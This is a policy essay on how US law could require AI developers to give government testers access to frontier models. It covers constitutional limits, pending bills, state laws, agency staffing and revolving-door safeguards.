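The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search that found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard, because the business was "closely regulated" and its owner could expect little privacy. To inspect such a business without a warrant, the government must still have a substantial interest in regulating it, must need warrantless inspections to do so, and must limit when, where and what its inspectors can search.

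*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made this exception look narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. It observed that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and that hotels posed no comparable danger. AI has a shorter history of regulation than any of the four, though a model that can attack a power grid is more dangerous than a hotel. Congress can avoid most of this argument by requiring tests to be scheduled in advance and letting developers take objections to an independent official. Surprise inspections of a developer's offices would be much harder to defend in court.

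A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) treats trade secrets as property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency could use the data when considering rival products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that Monsanto might have a claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It had no claim for data it submitted later, because by then it knew how the agency could use and disclose the data, and it accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

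The government's legal position would therefore be fairly strong if it borrowed a model, tested it, kept it secret and deleted its copy. Its position would be weaker if the NSA kept the model for its own hacking, or if an agency showed a developer's methods to a competitor. A law that stated the permitted uses in advance would help, but it might not settle the matter. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Developers relying on that case would have to argue that frontier models are not comparable to dangerous pesticides.

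Free speech matters more for the reports that accompany a test than for the handover itself. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing facts because they were uncontroversial and would prevent deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it rejected a California rule requiring pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice concerned services offered by other providers and a controversial subject.

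A duty to report how many tasks a model completed resembles the rule in *Zauderer*. A company forced to publish an opinion that its model threatened humanity would have a good defence under *NIFLA*. An order to retrain a model raises the question of whether training choices are protected expression, which Rozenshtein considers unsettled. Lending the existing model for testing would mostly avoid that question.

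### Why access is easier to order than effort

Even if Congress required AI developers to give access and the courts upheld the law, it would be hard to enforce how much effort their engineers put in. A penalty for providing too little access could even reduce that effort.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks well and others badly or not at all. A bonus for a measurable task makes the worker shift effort to it from tasks that nobody measures. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the neglected task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

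A fine for providing too little access works like a bonus for providing more. Either can lead a company to give testers less advice, but only if providing access and giving advice compete for the same people's time. If an engineer has to sit beside the testers to keep the model running, access and advice may increase together.

In a hypothetical case, the law requires a developer to give testers 200 hours of access in the month before release and fines it for every missing hour. In earlier, voluntary tests, the developer's engineers spent 15 hours keeping the system running and 25 advising the testers. They still have only 40 hours in total, but now they spend 35 on backup accounts and records to prove compliance, and 5 on written answers that a lawyer checks.

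The testers receive all 200 hours and every document on the list. The model completes three of ten tasks in a simulated attack on a power company. The developer's engineers know that it completed six when they let it keep notes between attempts and work for a day instead of an hour. Nobody asked about notes, and the law does not require the developer to mention them. The developer has complied fully, but the government believes the model is half as capable as it is. A bigger fine would probably also end the last five hours of advice.

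Some developers would help without a legal duty, as OpenAI did when it built special versions of its systems for UK AISI, apparently because it wanted to find the faults. The danger is greatest with a company that would prefer the test to find no faults.

### Rules that could bring out candid advice

A *duty of candour* would require a developer to volunteer what the testers need to know. American nuclear operators already have a similar duty to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complete and accurate information, and to report any discovery with significant implications for public safety within two working days. An AI law could require the developer to disclose the best result it has obtained on similar tasks, the settings it used, and any evidence that the official test underestimates the model's abilities. Since these are facts and not opinions, the requirement should be easier to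 defend under *Zauderer*. They also leave records, so an investigator who later found the score of six in the company's logs could prove that the company had withheld it.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. A developer's lawyers and account managers could handle the easily measured tasks, such as providing hours and documents, while a few named engineers took part in the test only as advisers. The law could let these engineers talk to the testers without a lawyer approving each message, and could stop the government from using their explanations as grounds to exclude the company from contracts. This protection should not prevent an agency from acting on a dangerous flaw it learned about from the engineers. The engineers would also need protection from their own employer, which whistleblower rules could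 provide.

A law could also require the testing agency to send its findings to the developer within a fixed number of days, along with the prompts and logs that produced them, and could give some of the developer's engineers clearance to see the secret parts. Such a rule would have addressed Anthropic's complaint in June about missing evidence. An early exchange might also have corrected the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could alter Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later abandoned in court. Congress could enforce this duty more easily than candour, because it controls the agency's budget and can check when the agency sent the findings.

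## Laws and bills that require cooperation

At the end of 2026, no American statute required a frontier developer to let the government test a model before release. The European Union could demand access to models on its market. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois also required an outside audit. Three bills in Congress would go further, while the White House accord addressed some of the same issues through promises. Several of these measures apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which few companies can afford.

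| Instrument | Covers | Who must work with whom | What they must provide | Deadline | If the government is late | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Provider with the European Commission and its experts | Documents, answers, access to the model | Set in each request | Sales continue | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
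| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Developer with outside evaluators | Access for independent testing | Before the model goes on sale | No government step | None of its own | Voluntary, in use |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer reports to the state | Safety framework, report on each model, summaries of internal risks | At release, and every three months for internal risks | Release does not wait | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
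| California SB 813 | Private bodies that assess AI models | Assessors with the state | Evidence of sound methods | None for developers | The assessor waits | Loss of state recognition | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developer reports to a state office | Safety framework, incident reports | Continuing | Release does not wait | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
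| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer with an independent auditor | Safety framework, records for the audit | Yearly audit | Release does not wait | Civil penalties | Enacted |
| American AI Security Act | Powerful models that Commerce Department rules will define | Developer with the NSA | Access, training details, test results, release plans | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | Release depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Pending in the House |
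| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | The largest developers with a licensed verifier | Unredacted records, systems, staff | A report at least every six months | Release does not wait, and emergency orders lapse | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Pending in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Developer with the Energy Department | Code, training data and weights on request | Before release | No automatic release | At least $1 million a day | Pending in the Senate |
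| White House accord | Six signatories | Company with its own auditor and board | Controls, audits, reports to the board | An auditor by the end of December | No government step | None | Voluntary |

### What Europe and the states already require

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act makes providers keep, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations and require access to the model by technical means, including access to its source code.

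These are strong powers of access. The closest they come to joint work is a "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold with the provider, before asking for access, about the provider's own tests and safeguards. If the provider's engineers had got a better result from the model than the official test was likely to, the Office could learn of it there. But the Act doesn't oblige the Office to hold the dialogue or the engineers to volunteer advice.

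The Commission's 2025 code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories promise to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that could pose the most serious risks, and to give some evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company is excused from bringing in evaluators if it searches in good time and finds none who are qualified, so that promise depends on the supply of evaluators. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, which is a modest safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

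California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A developer must state how far it used outside evaluators for a new model, but it doesn't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act is similar and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state requirement for yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

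Audits are worth little unless people can distinguish competent auditors from merely compliant ones. SB 813 addresses this problem by focusing on the private bodies that assess models. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois has a requirement to hire an auditor, and each state could benefit from adopting the other's measure. Neither state can give auditors the NSA's classified knowledge of threats.

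In the one-page White House accord, the signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. They also promise to meet regularly to set standards, which is cooperation between rivals but has raised antitrust concerns. The accord assigns the government no tasks. It says only that writing the commitments into law may make sense "over time", as Crowell & Moring note.

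### Three bills in Congress

Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. The NSA would examine each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. This examination would be broader than the voluntary review under Trump's June order, which covers only hacking.

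The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above a computing threshold must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the government licenses.

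An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules, however weak those rules are, while a verifier judges whether the rules, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, which would have been its first real power over the industry. The July bill gives that power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead.

Under the bill, a developer passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. This is an odd test, because a verifier may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid, but it has no special skill in estimating what the same model will do for medicine or economic growth. A developer could defend weak safeguards by predicting enormous benefits, and the verifier would have trouble proving it wrong.

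Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and a developer could not release one without taking part. The department could ask for the code, training data and weights. The sponsors consider the bill's attention to extreme scenarios a strength, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill is the strictest of the three about release. It would also give the government a company's most valuable secrets, so the question of compensation for trade secrets would be hardest to avoid under this bill.

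### One release under two of the bills

Suppose a developer in the top tier finishes a model on 1 March and wants to sell it on 1 April. The model completes three of ten tasks in a simulated attack, though the company's engineers have seen it complete six.

Under the American AI Security Act, the company gives the NSA access on 1 March and submits information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. These papers should include the engineers' score of six if it came from a formal safety test, but may not if it came from informal experimenting. The NSA has until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension. It might recommend that only vetted customers be able to use the model on computer networks, and the company would generally have to comply before release, which is much more than CAISI can demand now.

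So far the company has only submitted material and followed instructions. None of the duties MeriTalk describes would require the NSA and the company's engineers to plan the test together, discuss the score or agree on a fix. The bill mainly requires cooperation among agencies, as the Commerce Department must coordinate its rules with the NSA and the Defense Department. If the NSA has not finished testing by 30 April, the company may release the model, even if another day of testing would have produced a bad result.

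The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a company to wait before releasing a model. By the day of release, the company must publish a report on the model that includes the results of its own risk assessments. Its verifier works continuously and reports at least twice a year, so a model may come out months after one report and months before the next. But the verifier can ask for unredacted records, systems and staff at any time, so it can meet with the engineers and ask how to get the best performance out of the model. No other American law or bill in the table comes as close to joint work.

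The verifier learns about the score of six on 10 April, when the model is already on sale, and decides that its favourable finding from January no longer holds. It has a week to send a supplementary report to the developer and the under secretary. Because both must receive the report at the same time, the developer has no official chance to soften the wording first. If the report arrives on 17 April, the developer has until 24 April to describe what it will do about the problem. The verifier then has another week to judge whether that is enough, and the under secretary receives the developer's response and the verifier's opinion by 8 May.

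This exchange requires the two sides to argue about a specific repair in writing and on a timetable, which most testing agreements do not. It also leaves the model on sale for five weeks after the first release date. The verifier can act faster only if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". It must then refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

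Candour is still a weak point. The bill gives the verifier access on request and penalises material omissions in the developer's report to the under secretary, but that report mostly summarises what the verifier found. Engineers who know about the six but are never asked the right question could probably keep quiet without breaking the law.

The NSA has no part in this process. A verifier might therefore find that the model can do six of the tasks but not know whether hostile states can already do them without it. If Congress passed both bills, the NSA would know about the attackers and the verifier would know about the company, but they would not have to talk to each other. A short amendment could require the NSA to discuss its results with a verifier that has security clearance, and with named engineers, before the 30 days end.

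### When the evaluator runs out of time

Under the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, since models could be released untested if CAISI cannot keep pace with the companies.

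Khan's reasoning about OpenAI's plan also applies to the American AI Security Act. If the NSA could finish two reviews a month and five developers each submitted a model on the same day, it would complete four reviews by the end of the extension, and the fifth model would go on sale without one. Substantial modifications would add to the queue. A developer with something to hide could deliberately submit its model in a busy month, although the NSA could review the most worrying model first.

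Developers have a fair reason for wanting a deadline. Without one, an understaffed agency could keep a product off the market by being slow, and an administration quarreling with a company could do so on purpose. It would be better to keep the deadline but make a missed one harder to ignore. The law could pause the deadline while the NSA waits for documents the developer owes it, and require the agency to explain every unfinished review to Congress. Congress would also have to pay for enough testers.

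The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier begins only after the government has licensed one that can take on a client, so if the Commerce Department licensed no verifiers, the central part of the law would not take effect. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

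Khan doubts that a private market is the best way to supply verifiers. There are only about five frontier developers, and Khan argues that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent. Fathom, an advocacy group, welcomes the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Khan has the better case on independence, because a verifier with so few possible clients would lose a large part of its income if one left. But the government would first have to hire the staff, which it has not managed to do for CAISI.

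The commerce secretary's emergency orders are temporary. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the permitted 30 days to decide, five days remain to issue a final order. If the secretary doesn't issue one in that time, the provisional order lapses, and the secretary can issue a second one only on materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

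This procedure would treat companies better than the export controls on Mythos and Fable did. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind an order, whereas Anthropic complained in June that it had seen almost none. Judges could review a final order quickly. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, although an administration could still claim another reason, such as foreign espionage. However, the secretary may hesitate to rely on intelligence if the developer must then see it.

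### The case for and against a mandate

Gottheimer argues that some models are too dangerous for the government's access to them to depend on a company's consent. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the June order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He denies wanting to hold the industry back. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying the aim is to deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way".

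A mandate would also protect careful companies from careless competitors. A developer that waits 30 days for a test loses a month to a rival that does not, and that month may be worth billions. If both must wait, neither gains by skipping the test. This may be partly why developers have asked for compulsory tests. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed a test. The two companies agree that Congress should require tests but disagree about whether a failed test should stop a product.

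The public seems to want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This result supports action in general but doesn't help much in deciding whether the NSA should have 30 days or 60.

The best argument against a mandate is that much of the science needed for testing doesn't exist yet. Khan points out that experts have no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape its developer's control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Even cyber and biological tests lack agreed methods. If a law required such tests now, agencies would have to write the methods later with help from the companies being tested, which would know more about the subject than anyone else involved.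 This cooperation would give the government expertise but also let the industry influence its own rules.

Mandates can also protect large companies from new competitors. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up becomes a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that spend billions. However, the under secretary can raise the act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power, so a small company might one day train a dangerous model that the act does not cover.

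Trump's objection that strict rules would let China catch up is weaker against a 30-day review than against a licensing process of uncertain length. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons in September, so a leading developer might accept a month's delay.

On balance, requiring developers to submit the most capable models for a short, well-funded review seems justified. The case for making companies use private verifiers is less certain until some exist and have shown that they find problems the companies miss.

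### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override, or *preempt*, state laws on subjects it regulates. Developers want this because they would rather follow one set of rules than several. Many state officials and Democrats fear that Congress would replace working laws with weak ones.

The dispute over state AI laws predates these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Amodei had called the ban "too blunt". That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive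 Discussion Draft* (2026).

The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Business Software Alliance and another industry group supported it. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, objected to the override, and the Democrats who lead the House Commission on AI said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

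The FRONTIER Act is narrower but permanent. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But California might argue in court that a law already in force in 2026 was not "new".

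Supporters of the override reasonably object to wasted effort. A developer that writes slightly different versions of the same report for California, New York, Illinois and the federal government uses staff who could be helping testers. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the bill, warns in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make America fall behind China. But the three existing laws have much in common, and the FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from them, so the patchwork is still mostly a prediction.

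Khan warned in June that Congress might override state laws before the federal replacement worked. The FRONTIER Act would do this. It does not delay the override, but developers would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit until a year after enactment. A developer that must publish its framework under SB 53 today might not have to publish one during that year. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty starts.

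Trahan has since moved away from her own bill on this point. On 19 November she published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This removes the risk of a gap but gives developers much less of the uniformity they wanted, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

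### The Congress that sits from January 2027

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. In late November, his co-author was rewriting the bill, and it looked unlikely to pass before that Congress ended.

The new majorities favour a mandate. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes and no Democrat defects.

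Several Democrats will also compete to write the law. Ted Lieu of California, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He would reject federal rules that set a ceiling on what states may require. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, proposes a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, is joining the House and wants independently verified safety standards with fines. Senator Bernie Sanders would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

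Lawmakers who want agencies to share a task may first have to divide it among their own committees. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), while the American AI Security Act went to those on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it might take work from them.

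Disclosure and outside audit requirements have the best chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support both. Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, which may lose her some of that support. A compulsory NSA review is less likely to pass because Trump's order ruled out this kind of preclearance. But it has a Republican sponsor and a national security purpose, so its supporters might try to attach it to the annual defence bill, as lawmakers were already trying to do with limits on chip exports.

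If Congress does nothing, the states will probably keep passing laws. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress. States can require more audits and reports, but they cannot order the NSA to share its knowledge with a company's engineers.

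## Careers, secondments and embedded inspectors

AI testing laws need people to carry them out, and few people know both how a developer trains its models and what CAISI or the NSA needs to find out. The American armed services had a similar shortage before 1986 because their best officers had little reason to take posts outside their own service. Congress responded by requiring officers to serve in a post working with other services before they could become generals or admirals. The government does not decide whom OpenAI or Anthropic promotes, so AI testing needs another way to help the careers of people who work in both industry and government.

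### The joint tour

According to *Military Personnel* (2002), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the US military services used to give their most talented officers key jobs inside their own service and promote them there. An officer who spent years on a joint staff was out of sight of the superiors who would decide the next promotion, and might have annoyed them by arguing against the service's interests.

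Title IV of the Goldwater-Nichols Act barred officers from promotion to brigadier general, or the Navy's equivalent, unless they had held a *joint duty assignment* or the secretary of defense granted a waiver. These assignments were postings outside an officer's own service that gave significant experience of joint work, and the secretary had to publish a list of them. Training courses did not count. A posting had to last at least three and a half years, or three for generals and admirals.

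The services could still have sent weak officers to the joint posts and relied on waivers for their favourites, so Title IV also set promotion targets. Officers on the Joint Staff, and specialists in joint work, had to be promoted at least as often as officers at their own service's headquarters. Officers in other joint posts had to match their service's average promotion rate. If a service missed a target, the secretary had to tell Congress immediately and explain how he would respond. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs also chose a member of each promotion board that considered joint officers and reviewed the board's decisions.

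Suppose a Navy commander in 1984 wants to become an admiral and can choose between a job at Navy headquarters and a joint job on a regional commander's staff. The headquarters job puts him among the admirals who will judge him, while the joint job takes him away from them and does little for his career. By 1990 he needs a joint tour to become an admiral, and his superiors must explain to Congress if officers who take such tours fall behind in promotions. He will probably take the joint job, but only once, because he also needs time at sea.

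GAO surveyed and interviewed more than 500 officers in joint posts. Many regarded a joint assignment as a good career move, and 51 per cent called it a defined part of their career path. That share ranged from 57 per cent in the Air Force to 29 per cent in the Marine Corps. About half of all mid-grade officers had served in at least one joint post by 2002.

### Waivers and missed targets

The promotion targets took a long time to work. GAO compared the promotion results of mid-grade officers in two periods.

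| Officers | Had to match | Target met, 1988–1994 | Target met, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Joint Staff | Their service's headquarters staff | 63% | 92% |
| Joint specialists | Their service's headquarters staff | 50% | 74% |
| In other joint posts | All officers in their service | 50% | 71% |

The averages combine services with very different results. Every year from 1988 to 2001, the Navy missed the target for promoting officers in the "other joint posts" group to captain. The Army met its equivalent target for promotion to colonel only twice.

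The share of new generals and admirals with joint experience rose from 51 per cent in 1995 to 80 per cent in 1999, but one in four still needed a waiver in 2001. Some waivers are clearly reasonable, such as those for doctors and chaplains. Waivers "for the good of the service" deserve more scrutiny because they can cover almost anyone a service wants to promote. The department approved 185 of these between 1989 and 2001, or 11 per cent of promotions to this level. The number fell from 25 in 1995 to 3 in 1999, before the secretary limited them to 10 per cent of promotions in 2000. The joint-experience rule probably needed more than a decade to take full effect because officers who were already senior in 1986 had planned their careers without it.

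Title IV's provisions for specialists worked badly. Congress reserved at least 1,000 critical posts for them and later reduced the number to 800. In 2001 specialists held only 331 of the 808 posts the department had designated, other officers held 311, and the rest were empty. Commanders who asked for a waiver most often said that the best candidate was not a specialist.

The promotion target helped to cause the shortage. Specialists as a group had to be promoted at a rate that kept up with the headquarters staff, so the services designated few of them. Officers also avoided the label because they feared it would bring repeated joint postings and keep them away from their own service too long. The number of specialists fell by 56 per cent between 1990 and 1997. In December 2001 Congress lowered the target for three years, and the department began to designate about 2,700 officers who already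 qualified.

GAO blamed the Defense Department for never working out how many specialists it needed. The department replied that provisions of the Goldwater-Nichols Act kept it from planning properly. It had long asked for looser rules. *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (Brown, 2000) lists its proposals, which included a simpler label for specialists and an end to the linked promotion comparisons. From 2007 a points system let officers earn credit for shorter periods of joint work, such as a deployment to Iraq. The Senate began another review of the Act in November 2015, according to *Goldwater-Nichols and the Evolution of Officer Joint Professional Military Education (JPME)* (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A year later Congress cut the minimum joint tour to two years but still required future generals to gain joint experience.

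### Two attempts to copy the rule for civilians

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress wanted intelligence officers to know each other's agencies. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Director of National Intelligence to make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion to certain senior posts, and to follow Title IV of the Goldwater-Nichols Act as far as possible. John Negroponte, the first director, issued the rules in 2006. Working out the details took another year, because staff at the CIA, the NSA and the FBI had different employers and personnel systems. Under the rules, a civilian normally needed at least a year of joint duty to become a senior executive. A later director renewed the programme in 2013.

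President Bush tried something broader by executive order in May 2007, partly because of the confused federal response to Hurricane Katrina. Under his National Security Professional Development programme, officials across the government, from diplomats to emergency planners, would train together and work in each other's departments. The programme had a steering committee and a small coordinating office, but each department largely decided which employees to include and paid for them from its own budget. A posting in another department never became a general requirement for promotion. The programme lost momentum after Bush left office, and Congress later authorised a smaller rotation scheme.

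The intelligence programme was more likely to last. It had a basis in statute, one director could decide which postings counted, and, most importantly, analysts who ignored it could miss a promotion. Its task was also easier, because intelligence officers already had clearances and did similar work, whereas a diplomat may be of limited use to an emergency agency for the first few months.

The intelligence programme already covers the NSA's civilian staff, so it offers an easy way to help CAISI. The Director of National Intelligence could probably let an NSA analyst count a year at CAISI as joint duty. CAISI would gain someone who understood classified threats, and the analyst would not have to give up a promotion. Jay Clayton, the current director, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he has his own reason to want the two agencies to work together.

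### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

Most federal salaries are capped at $197,200 in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the pay scales for senior scientists and technical experts, which reach $228,000, and adding retention bonuses. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The top of the government's special scales is about 41 per cent of that salary, and they offer nothing to match the shares. A head of department earns more than an ordinary engineer, but shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary at any level. Britain has the same problem, and UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000.

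Some people who have worked at AI companies still join government. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, leads CAISI's work on AI safety, according to Transformer. The chance to compare rival companies' models and work with classified knowledge may appeal to researchers who have already earned enough money.

The Federation also recommends special hiring powers. *Direct hire* lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, and the *excepted service* covers jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. Both help an agency make an offer before a company does, but neither makes the job more secure.

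Job security became a serious concern in January 2025, when the White House personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees. These include new recruits, officials who have just changed agencies and some newly promoted managers. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, points out that virtually all the institute's staff were on probation, so mass dismissals would have destroyed it. The personnel office then clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute had avoided them by the time the essay appeared. But researchers considering a pay cut to join the government could see how easily they might lose the job. Probation also discourages transfers between agencies, because an experienced official who moves can be put back on it.

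Security clearances further narrow the pool of recruits. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months and normally requires US citizenship, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work on AI in the United States. CAISI can give recruits unclassified work while they wait, but it needs cleared staff for the classified cyber tests now.

A *secondment*, in which someone works elsewhere temporarily and then returns to their employer, avoids part of the pay problem. A 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and the lender can keep paying their salary. The law does not cover for-profit companies. The Pentagon can exchange staff with industry under a separate power, so the NSA could probably borrow an OpenAI engineer more easily than CAISI could.

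The US Office of Personnel Management, led by Scott Kupor, launched a related scheme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It recruits technologists for about two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI, have agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. The prospect of these jobs makes government service more attractive, but it also means some officials will expect to work for the companies their agencies oversee.

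### Testing a company one hopes to join

Federal law bars officials from handling a matter that affects a company if they own shares in it or are negotiating for a job there. After leaving government, they may generally work for the company, but they may not represent it before the government on a specific matter they handled. A CAISI tester could examine a developer's model in March, apply to the developer in May and start work there in June, as long as they stopped working on its models before the job talks began.

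Economists have found evidence both for and against the suspicion that officials go easy on future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more people moved between bank regulators and the private sector when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise.

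An AI tester could likewise win a job offer by finding a flaw that the company had missed. This incentive is healthy but limited. As long as CAISI keeps its reports secret, the company under test is one of the few employers that can see how good the tester is, and it may not want to hire someone whose report delayed a product. If CAISI published its findings, the tester could build a reputation with other employers.

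A *cooling-off period* prevents someone from joining a company for a fixed time after examining it. The 2004 intelligence law imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners who had the main responsibility for examining a bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. Congress acted after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for Riggs, which turned out to have been handling money for the dictator Augusto Pinochet.

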